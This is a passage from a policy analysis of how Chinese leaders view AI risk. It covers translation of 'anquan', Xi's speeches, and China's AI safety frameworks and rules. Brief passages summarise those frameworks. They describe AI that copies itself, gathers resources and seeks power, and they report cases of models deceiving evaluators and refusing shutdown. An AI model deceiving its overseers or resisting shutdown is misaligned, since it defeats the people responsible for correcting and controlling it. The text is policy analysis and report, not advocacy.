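# How China's leaders understand AI danger, and the prospects for US-China agreement on AI risk

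## How China decides on AI, and how outsiders learn what its leaders think

China and the United States develop most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 their presidents, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, met three times and discussed AI, and in September the two governments announced an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. How much further they could go depends partly on what China's leaders believe about AI. If those leaders fear losing control of their own systems, they have a reason to accept limits on them, but they would want something quite different out of a deal if their main fear is an American cyberattack or a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions.

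Outsiders have to infer what China's leaders think about AI from prepared speeches, official summaries, regulations and second-hand accounts. Each of these comes from a part of the Chinese state with its own job, so it helps to know what each part does.

### Who decides

The Communist Party holds political power in China. Xi is the party's general secretary as well as head of state. Below him are the Politburo, a body of about two dozen top leaders, and its seven-member Standing Committee, which holds most of the power. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, runs the government. Party commissions, each a group of senior leaders overseeing one field, rank above the ministries.

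After the May 2026 summit, Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, mapped this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He says ministries and agencies write almost all AI regulations, while the State Council issues the major development plans. Leaders above them give political direction and approval but do not usually get into the details of a regulation. The main civilian bodies divide the work roughly as follows.

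| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the binding rules; runs model registration and testing before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is going; funds large national projects |
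| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, standards and technical testing; co-signs the CAC's AI rules |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |

These bodies' ties to top leaders matter more than their formal rank. The CAC is also the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The science ministry has had a similar double role since 2023, when the party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and put Ding Xuexiang in charge. Ding ranks sixth on the Standing Committee, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. The NDRC has ties to Ding, Li Qiang and above all He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who once ran it and whose protégé runs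 it today.

Influence has also moved between agencies. In its history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, names the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020. The CAC then took the lead on regulation. After ChatGPT appeared, the gap with the United States alarmed the leadership, which apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating the other agencies. Sheehan inferred this unannounced role from conversations and small signs, such as the NDRC signing important regulations second since mid-2023, and he calls parts of his account informed speculation. He also heard that the NDRC oversees CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

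The military is the hardest part for outsiders to see. It answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the State Council, so a promise about weapons would need to involve people who do not normally attend meetings on AI regulation. A report by IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies global conflict, describes a drive to integrate the most strategic parts of China's civilian and military technology.

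### Who speaks to Washington

The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the party's foreign affairs commission also attended.

In 2026 trade negotiators took over the task. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement that He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would set up an AI dialogue in their role as lead trade negotiators. They held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) placed it explicitly under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". A senior Chinese official with a working relationship in Washington now handles AI,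 but because he also negotiates tariffs, China may be offering a friendly line on AI in exchange for something else.

The Foreign Ministry still does much of the public talking. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The ministry also has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke at a conference in Xi'an (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Sun is also director general of the ministry's arms control department, which Sheehan thinks would be a better lead for AI talks than the regional desk that went to Geneva.

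When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the officials beside him included Cai Qi, He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the finance minister and the head of the NDRC. The list, from the Taiwanese news report *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* (UDN), does not include Ding Xuexiang or anyone from the science ministry or the armed forces. This fits a pattern Sheehan finds throughout the system, in which the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, and powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. The CAC, which would know most about testing AI models, has little history of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

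Diplomats classify such talks by the authority of the participants. Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments, and they are the only talks in which participants can commit a state to anything. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together researchers or former officials who hold no government authority. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend informally. Participants in unofficial talks can speak more freely and take ideas home, but outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone with power listens to them afterwards.

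### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" from accidents and "security" against enemies, so translators into English must choose a meaning that the Chinese writer may have left open.

The translation of *anquan* affects what English readers learn about Xi's words in Shenzhen. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), written for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, 防范人工智能安全风险 ("guard against AI *anquan* risks"), and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Global Times, a party-run English-language paper, translated the risks as "safety risks" in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), an Indian report that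 quotes Xinhua, used "security risks".

If the word is translated as "safety", Xi sounds worried about machines that malfunction or escape human control. If it is translated as "security", he could equally mean hackers, a hostile state with better models, or writing that undermines the party, which treats its hold on power as a matter of national security. The clause about human control favours "safety", but not conclusively, since keeping humans in control is also a standard demand about weapons.

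Translation can make Chinese policy appear to change when it hasn't. In 2018 DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, rendered one of Xi's stock phrases as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Translators at Georgetown University rendered the same phrase as "safety, reliability, and controllability" in their version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An English reader comparing the two might conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety in seven years, though he had used the same word, *anquan*, both times. Chinese drafters also use the word in both senses. In English, one sentence of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, includes commitments both to "ensure AI safety" and to deal with risks to "national security", and *anquan* is the Chinese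 for both "safety" and "security".

### Which dangers they may mean

An official who warns of AI "risks" may have any of at least five things in mind.

- Political instability: AI that produces or spreads content the party considers a threat to its rule. This was the CAC's main concern for most of the past five years. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a Chinese standard for generative AI with 31 listed risks and found violations of "core socialist values" at the top.
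- Misuse: people who use a working system to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The culprit may be a criminal or a rival government. Analysts at the Asia Society wrote in May 2026 that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had sharpened Chinese fears of US models as cyber weapons.
- Accidents: systems that fail without anyone intending harm, such as a faulty model in a hospital or a power grid.
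- Military escalation: AI that speeds up or distorts decisions in a crisis, so that a clash grows into a war.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it.

Shikong (失控), the ordinary Chinese term for loss of control, needs to be read as carefully as anquan. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide over life and death. Tencent News used the term in its headline, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. But Jiang was answering a question about the US military, and his complaint was that the American government puts too few restraints on its own use of AI. Someone counting Chinese statements that contain the term would wrongly classify this one as a warning about AI escaping human control.

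Researchers disagree about how far Chinese officials share Western worries about AI. Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project analysis in July 2025, thinks Western researchers have imagined a convergence, because the Chinese state primarily means political control when it talks about AI safety. Sheehan agrees about the origins of the CAC's rules but argues that the agency's concerns have broadened over the past two years or so. His best evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under the CAC published in September 2025, after Colville's analysis. The framework gives considerable space to extreme risks such as loss of human control. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency can take on new concerns without giving up its old one. Outsiders then have to work out which concern the drafters of each text had in mind.

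Falling behind in AI is another danger, though it is rarely discussed as a safety issue. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Politburo's 2025 meeting about AI, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that Chinese leaders probably see a lag in AI development as an existential threat. If he is right, they have to weigh any restraint on Chinese developers against the risk of falling behind.

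### What each kind of evidence can show

Binding rules are the strongest evidence of what the Chinese state takes seriously, because companies have to obey them and officials have to put effort into enforcing them. They are weaker evidence of what individual leaders think. A testing requirement shows what the CAC wants and what its superiors were willing to approve, but it doesn't prove that Xi has thought about the risk it addresses.

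Spending is the next kind of evidence about what China's leaders think. The Wire China noted that in March 2025 the NDRC announced a state investment fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion, on the same day that the government promised more funding for AI in robots. Such large sums are hard to explain as diplomacy, and they show that China's leaders want to build AI. Spending as much to prevent AI disasters would be very good evidence that they fear them.

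Leaders' speeches rank below both because talking commits leaders to less, and a full text is better evidence than a readout, which is a government's own published summary of a meeting. But readouts are more deliberate than they look. An important source of readouts is the study session, a Politburo meeting where an expert lectures on one subject and Xi then speaks about it. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, one lecturer prepared for over three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. The sessions are mostly meant to broadcast views Xi already holds, so a readout is a good record of what he wants officials to hear from him. It is a poor guide to details he prefers to leave vague, and the specialists in Webster and Loke's collection disagreed about how much was new in the 2025 readout.

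Foreigners' reports of private talks are the only evidence of what leaders say beyond the published text, and outsiders can seldom check them. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's readout includes Xi's general line about human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi may have said this and the drafters left it out, or Bessent may have presented a vague exchange as a firm agreement. Interpreting errors and a visitor's own hopes for the meeting can also distort such accounts.

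Remarks by advisers and scientists are plentiful, but they are the weakest evidence of what leaders think. They show which ideas circulate near the leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, presents Framework 2.0 as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Other advisers have different worries, and *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses Chinese authors who count Western "cognitive warfare" against China among the challenges. Readers can find an expert who holds nearly any view, so an expert's view alone doesn't show what the Politburo thinks.

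### Belief, diplomacy or both

The main difficulty is that a public statement can express a belief, serve a diplomatic purpose, or do both. A Chinese leader who calls for international caution on AI may fear the technology. He may also want to slow a competitor that is ahead, or to look responsible to countries that distrust Washington. The Asia Society analysts say that an AI safety protocol with the United States would serve Beijing's strategic interests, and also that Beijing's sense of urgency is real. Three tests help to distinguish these motives, though none is decisive.

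Outsiders can learn more from a statement when it requires a government to do something it would rather avoid, such as slowing its own companies, giving up a military option, opening itself to inspection or admitting a failure. Jiang Bin's criticism of the US military required none of these. Outsiders would have learned far more if he had announced a limit on China's own forces.

One way to judge whether Chinese leaders' statements on AI safety are more than diplomacy is to check whether they repeat them to domestic audiences. Ding Xuexiang stressed international cooperation on AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. At the Digital China Summit in 2026, he told a domestic audience that Chinese AI must be able to withstand external pressure. He also called for cooperation there, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes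 AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*, so the two speeches differ in emphasis. If he had raised safety only at Davos, diplomacy would be the likelier explanation.

ChinaTalk argues that whether Chinese leaders follow their words with action will show if they are serious about AI risk. This is the most important test, but it is slow. The Politburo held a study session on blockchain in 2019, and the industry ministry's guidelines quoting it came out in 2021, so we can conclude little from a few months of silence after a speech. Action can also mislead, because a system for testing models before release can be used to censor as easily as to prevent disasters.

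The result for Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is mixed. He gave up nothing by saying it, since it committed China only to talk. It did reach a domestic audience, because Xinhua published it in Chinese and the CAC posted it on its website the same day. As for action, the two presidents agreed to draw up a plan for the overall relationship, but Xinhua did not say what, if anything, the plan would include on AI.

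## What Xi Jinping said about AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Most of what outsiders know about Xi's view of AI risk comes from Xinhua's readout of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and his keynote speech at the July 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. He had never attended the conference in person before, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). The readout summarizes what he told party leaders, while the speech is a complete text for an audience that included foreign heads of state. Some of the differences between them therefore come from the occasion and need not mean that Xi changed his mind.

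### The 2025 study session

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured to the Politburo on 25 April 2025, and Xi spoke afterwards. Xinhua gave six paragraphs to Xi's remarks. He began by calling AI a strategic technology and telling officials to face up to the gaps in China's position. He then said he wanted China to build a system under its own control in basic research, advanced chips and basic software. Next he discussed data, computing power and upgrading industry, followed by tax policy, government purchasing, schools and training specialists.

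Xi addressed risk in the fifth paragraph, saying that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with an unprecedented opportunity. He told officials to write laws, policies and ethical rules faster, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The sixth paragraph is about international cooperation, especially help for the Global South.

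In the Georgetown translation, the paragraph on risk takes up 74 of about 580 words, or 13 percent. It requires officials to prepare for an emergency but doesn't mention any specific danger.

The Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI, on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. Xi's remarks there run to roughly 1,000 words in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). About 75 of them, in two sentences near the end, concern risk, law and ethics. Xi asked for better analysis and prevention of "potential risks" and mentioned national security in the same sentence. Just before that, he had called for wider use of AI in public security.

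By 2025 Xi was calling the risks "unprecedented" instead of "potential", and he had given officials a list of things to build. The readout also had a separate paragraph on risk, and it included a passage on the Global South that had no equivalent in 2018. Much of the rest had barely changed. Both times, Xi demanded mastery of core technologies and used the same stock phrase about *anquan*.

In Webster and Loke's collection, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the new wording Xi's most direct acknowledgement yet of AI safety concerns. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, pointed out that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two. But they found mechanisms similar to Xi's emergency systems in 2021 ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan the government revised in February 2025, and concluded that Xi was putting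 his authority behind existing priorities.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The readout doesn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, or AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It also doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. Zheng's field was computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner saw the choice of lecturer as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest developments.

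### What a readout can omit

A later study session shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from what an official summary leaves out. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo discussed "future industries", a category wider than AI. In the official summary, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi only tells officials to "guard against related risks".

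Northwest A&F University later posted the text of the speech itself, which was far more specific. Xi again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the risks he named were technology getting out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. He also told officials to study the frontiers of science, saying that a leader who doesn't understand new fields is like a blind man feeling an elephant.

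The drafters of the January readout had reduced "technology getting out of control" to "related risks". They could have done something similar in April 2025, so the absence of the term from that readout is weak evidence about whether Xi used it. This weakens Toner's argument, since Xi or Zheng may have discussed language models at length in private. It also weakens the case for a change of mind between 2018 and 2025, because the 2018 drafters may have cut warnings too. But the warning that the leadership wanted officials to hear did become stronger.

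### The Shanghai speech

Xi arranged his keynote of 17 July 2026 around four points: open and innovative development, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On risk, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI. He repeated the request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time asking all countries to build them. He also wanted countries to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control".

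Xi ended the paragraph in which he called for caution by criticizing countries that stretch the idea of national security too far and put their own security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, interpreted this as a rebuke to the United States for restricting the sharing of technology.

Near the end of his 2026 speech, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Full text* (2026), the official English version. This sentence drew the most attention. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, said she knew of no earlier time Xi had mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

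In the Chinese text, Xi tied the danger to the speed of AI progress more tightly than the English suggests. In a chain of "the faster, the more" clauses, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. In the same chain, he demanded that regulators judge precisely how much to regulate, which can mean not too much as well as not too little.

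The official translators also made China sound more devoted to safety than Xi did. They wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while Xi said in Chinese that it gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重).

A rough word count of the two English translations shows how Xi divided his attention. The count excludes the speech's opening greetings and Xinhua's account of Zheng's lecture.

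| Subject | 2025 readout | 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and how to control it | 13% | 12% |
| Basic research, chips and software | 16% | 0% |
| Industry, growth, data, policy support and talent | 38% | 16% |
| Global governance and help for other countries | 12% | 28% |
| General remarks, history, culture and other matters | 21% | 44% |

Risk took up about the same share of both texts, so anyone who thinks Xi became more worried between 2025 and 2026 has to rely on his choice of words and where he placed them.

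Xi dropped chips and self-reliance from the Shanghai speech, but he had not lost interest in them. Nine days earlier he had urged a meeting of Chinese scientists to speed up self-reliance and had named integrated circuits as a priority, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). In Shanghai he courted developing countries instead, promising them 5,000 places in AI training over five years, cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding of a Chinese-led international body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

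### Earlier warnings by other officials

Other senior Chinese figures warned about AI escaping control before Xi did. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes several of their statements. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

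Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the plainest warning in a speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023. He said the world had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He asked countries to prevent risks beyond human control, and he wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Neither of Xi's two texts contains anything as concrete. In Shanghai, Xi instead compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop both fast and steadily.

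An ambassador at the Security Council speaks for his government, so Chinese diplomats could already warn about AI beyond human control three years before Xi's speech. The change in 2026 was that Xi gave such a warning himself.

At Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang warned that if countries let their "reckless competition" in AI continue, they would meet a "grey rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted international rules, under the United Nations, so that AI would turn out to be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box. His warning may have reflected fear of the technology, but a general slowdown would also have suited China, which was trying to catch up with the United States while cut off from many of the best chips.

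At home, Ding urged members of China's two national academies in July 2026 to pursue self-reliance in technology and to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, gov.cn reported. Premier Li Qiang took a middle position at WAIC in July 2025, saying that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

### Has fear of AI reached the top?

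MIRI reasonably reads Xi's sentence in Shanghai as a warning that AI could escape human control. It also treats the sentence as part of a long record of Chinese willingness to coordinate. However, MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and its selection reflects that. It quotes Xi's passage on risk up to "always under human control" and stops just before he complains about national security. Such a collection can establish that Chinese officials have repeated the warning for years, but not how much it matters to them compared with chips and economic growth.

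Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, makes a better argument in DigiChina's 2026 forum. She says Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly or leave it to the end of a speech, but Xi has now made it the second of four points. She attributes the change to China's technical progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw the dangers of the most capable systems as distant and thought it was enough to regulate how companies used AI. Now Chinese companies are close to building such systems.

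Lu also sees a less flattering explanation, which is that China wants the world to adopt its models, and talking about safety helps reassure foreign customers and governments. She does not choose between the two explanations. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, is more confident that the concern affects what the government does. She expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release.

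Arcesati doubts that Xi was worried about the same thing as Western safety researchers. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks could mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves, such as unpredictable behaviour. But the day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that suggested a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power. If Xi shares that view, he may use "loss of control" to mean both people gradually handing over their decisions to machines and a system resisting being switched off. Each concern would give him a reason to want limits on AI, though probably different ones.

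The opposing view is that China's leaders want above all to win. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traces this aim from a 2017 national AI plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025. His evidence includes the 2018 study session, where Xi urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI, and the 2025 session, where Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. Johnson interprets calls in Chinese texts for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI as meaning AI that serves the party's priorities in internal security and military affairs. Bishop (2018), in his newsletter Sinocism, described the 2018 session on the day it took place as a bid to lead in a technology that would bring economic, social and military advantages.

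Johnson is right about the emphasis, since Xi devoted most of the 2025 session to building AI. His case that Xi wants AGI in particular is weaker. He accepts that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and he calls the 2025 remarks only a "tacit endorsement". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same readout. She thinks Beijing hopes to win by spreading AI through the economy and does not see the competition as a race to AGI. Johnson also wrote nine months before the Shanghai speech, so he could not consider Xi's explicit mention of loss of control when he interpreted "controllable".

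Other sceptics focus on Xi's audience. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's message at WAIC was for countries that have no frontier AI companies and fear exclusion from the AI economy. Vaid likewise describes the speech as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. This reading explains the offers of training and the attack on national security restrictions well, but the sentence on loss of control less so, because countries without frontier AI are mainly asking for access.

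The two camps are closer than they look. Someone can want to win a race and still fear an accident, and Xi expressed both concerns when he spoke of a steed that runs both fast and steadily. Costigan had suggested in 2025 that Beijing would promote AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. It is harder to tell what Xi would do when speed and control conflict, because neither text shows him facing that choice directly.

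### Cost, audience and action

Xi came closest to such a choice when he discussed open source, which means publishing AI models for anyone to download and change. A developer can't recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. Schaefer notes that this risk grows as models become more powerful, but also that China has a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology by giving its models away. Xi still encouraged open source in Shanghai. His speech didn't propose limits on Chinese developers or offer to let foreigners inspect their work. The only promises that would require China to give something up concerned training and technology for developing countries. Judged by what he offered to give up, his warnings are weak evidence of fear.

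Xi's warnings do better on the test of whether he also gives them to domestic audiences. The study sessions were meetings of the party's own leaders, and Xi named the danger of technology getting out of control in January 2026, six months before he mentioned it to foreigners. He also seems to have been blunter with Chinese scientists on 8 July than with his guests in Shanghai. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes his description of AI as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" and concludes that his tone has shifted from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong.

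Xinhua left that phrase out of its English report, which has only a general passage on the ethics and security of science. Chinese readers could buy the whole speech as a booklet, according to *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026), another Xinhua report. If Xi's officials had invented his worries for foreigners, they would more likely have included the phrase in the English report and left it out of the Chinese text.

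The Foreign Ministry's English summary of the Shanghai speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), similarly includes the line about human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. This suggests that the ministry did not consider that sentence the main message for foreign readers. It doesn't prove that anyone disliked the sentence, since any summary has to leave something out.

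The warning about loss of control wasn't the main message at home either. In a follow-up article for Chinese readers, Xinhua (2026) quoted the sentence about guiding AI with human wisdom, which comes immediately after the one on loss of control. The article's first heading was about AI as an engine of economic growth. Xi's warnings did reach Chinese audiences, but alongside much more prominent encouragement to build and use AI.

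It is harder to judge whether Xi's statements led to action. He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, in January 2026 and twice in July 2026. The repetition could mean that he cares about these systems, or that officials had been slow to build them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out five months after the April 2025 session. But Wagner and Zhou had pointed out in Webster and Loke's collection that China's standards agencies already had detailed work plans, so not every later document can be credited to Xi's speech.

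A restriction on powerful open models would be more telling, because it would slow the spread of Chinese technology that Xi has encouraged. Arcesati mentions media reports in July 2026 that Beijing might limit access to some of these models. Xi's motive would still be uncertain, because Beijing could impose the restriction out of fear of losing control of AI or of losing its technology to rivals.

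## China's rules for advanced AI

By late 2026 China had binding rules on AI services for the public and on cyber incidents. Most of what its government had published on loss of control, or on AI that helps people make weapons, was advice that companies could legally ignore. That was starting to change for AI agents, for which officials were drafting a mandatory safety standard.

| Instrument | Date | Does it bind AI developers? | Dangers it covers |
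|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Forbidden content, discrimination, breaches of privacy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Nearly everything, including weapons and loss of control |
| National emergency plan | Revised February 2025 | No, it instructs officials | AI safety in general |
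| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | In force November 2025 | Yes, as network operators | Harm to networks, systems and data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Yes, but its article on AI adds no duties for them | AI risk in general |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | It sets requirements, but the mandatory standard is still a draft | "Operational loss of control", data poisoning, system flaws |

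### What the binding rules require

The Interim Measures are the main rule for chatbots and similar products. Article 4 bans content that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country, and requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The CAC bases its registration and testing system on this article.

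Launching a service triggers these duties. Article 2 exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a model much stronger than any on the market and have no obligations to the CAC under the measures until launch. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Xiaomeng Lu described the result as an emphasis on safe applications, with only "modest requirements" for the underlying models.

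Regulators also still seem to look mainly for forbidden content and to pay little attention to catastrophic misuse or to systems that escape human control. Analysts reported this impression from Shanghai in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Sheehan's view that the CAC's concerns have broadened may still be right, because the documents the CAC sponsors have changed faster than what it enforces.

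The Cybersecurity Law first mentioned AI in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. In the new article, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules and monitor risks more closely. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, concluded that this creates no new binding duties for AI developers. The amendment did raise fines for breaching the law's existing duties. The draft that legislators published in September 2025 would have raised the maximum fine for companies to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*.

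The measures on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines for reporting them. According to Mondaq's summary, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to tell the police and the department that protects their sector. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, and officials then report the worst cases to the national level.

The national emergency plan more closely matches Xi's call for early warning and emergency response, but it only directs government departments to prepare for AI risks, among many others. A September 2025 guide on AI emergencies is more practical. It sorts incidents by type and into four levels of severity, according to AI Safety in China, but it is also only guidance.

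The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, sets priorities for officials but imposes no duties on developers. In their October 2025 proposals for the plan, party leaders asked for better laws and ethical rules on AI. They also named AI, along with biology, nuclear matters and space, among the fields in which China should strengthen its national security.

### The framework that names loss of control

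TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Such a system might compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The framework was published 22 months before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai.

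Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, describes how the danger might arise. An AI's intelligence could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap", after which the AI would gather resources, copy itself and seek power. This version also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, explained the change in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily (2025) reported him as saying that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, whereas a Western safety researcher would probably have named only the last of these.

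Version 2.0 also went further on misuse, and its treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is among the significant advances the Carnegie Endowment identifies, along with its attention to open-source models. The drafters proposed five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. For frontier AI, intelligence matters most, because an assessor can consider it before a model has many users.

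TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, nine days before the end of the first US-China AI dialogue. The announcement on Xinhua's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says research institutes and companies drafted it under the CAC's guidance. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It says people should be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of this development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

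Here, unlike in the 2024 text, the drafters are warning about something they think has begun. But a page later they call AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so they were hardly arguing for slowing down.

The drafters gave nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages to an appendix on agents. They say companies should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compared this to how an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff. It also noted that the drafters discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

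According to the same commentary, the framework classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as an "inherent" safety risk of AI. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese official who offers to discuss the risks listed in the framework with Americans could mean AI that resists shutdown or American restrictions on chips.

None of the three versions binds companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is "not mandatory", though regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) argues that the CAC prefers to exert influence through these yearly updates and has not rushed to write new binding law. This approach makes some sense for a technology that changes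 every few months, but it also allows the government to describe catastrophic risks in detail without requiring its companies to prevent them.

Chinese state institutions disagree about how urgent the problem is. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could lead to loss of control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The framework is therefore better evidence of the views of the CAC and its experts than of the leaders above them.

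### New rules for agents

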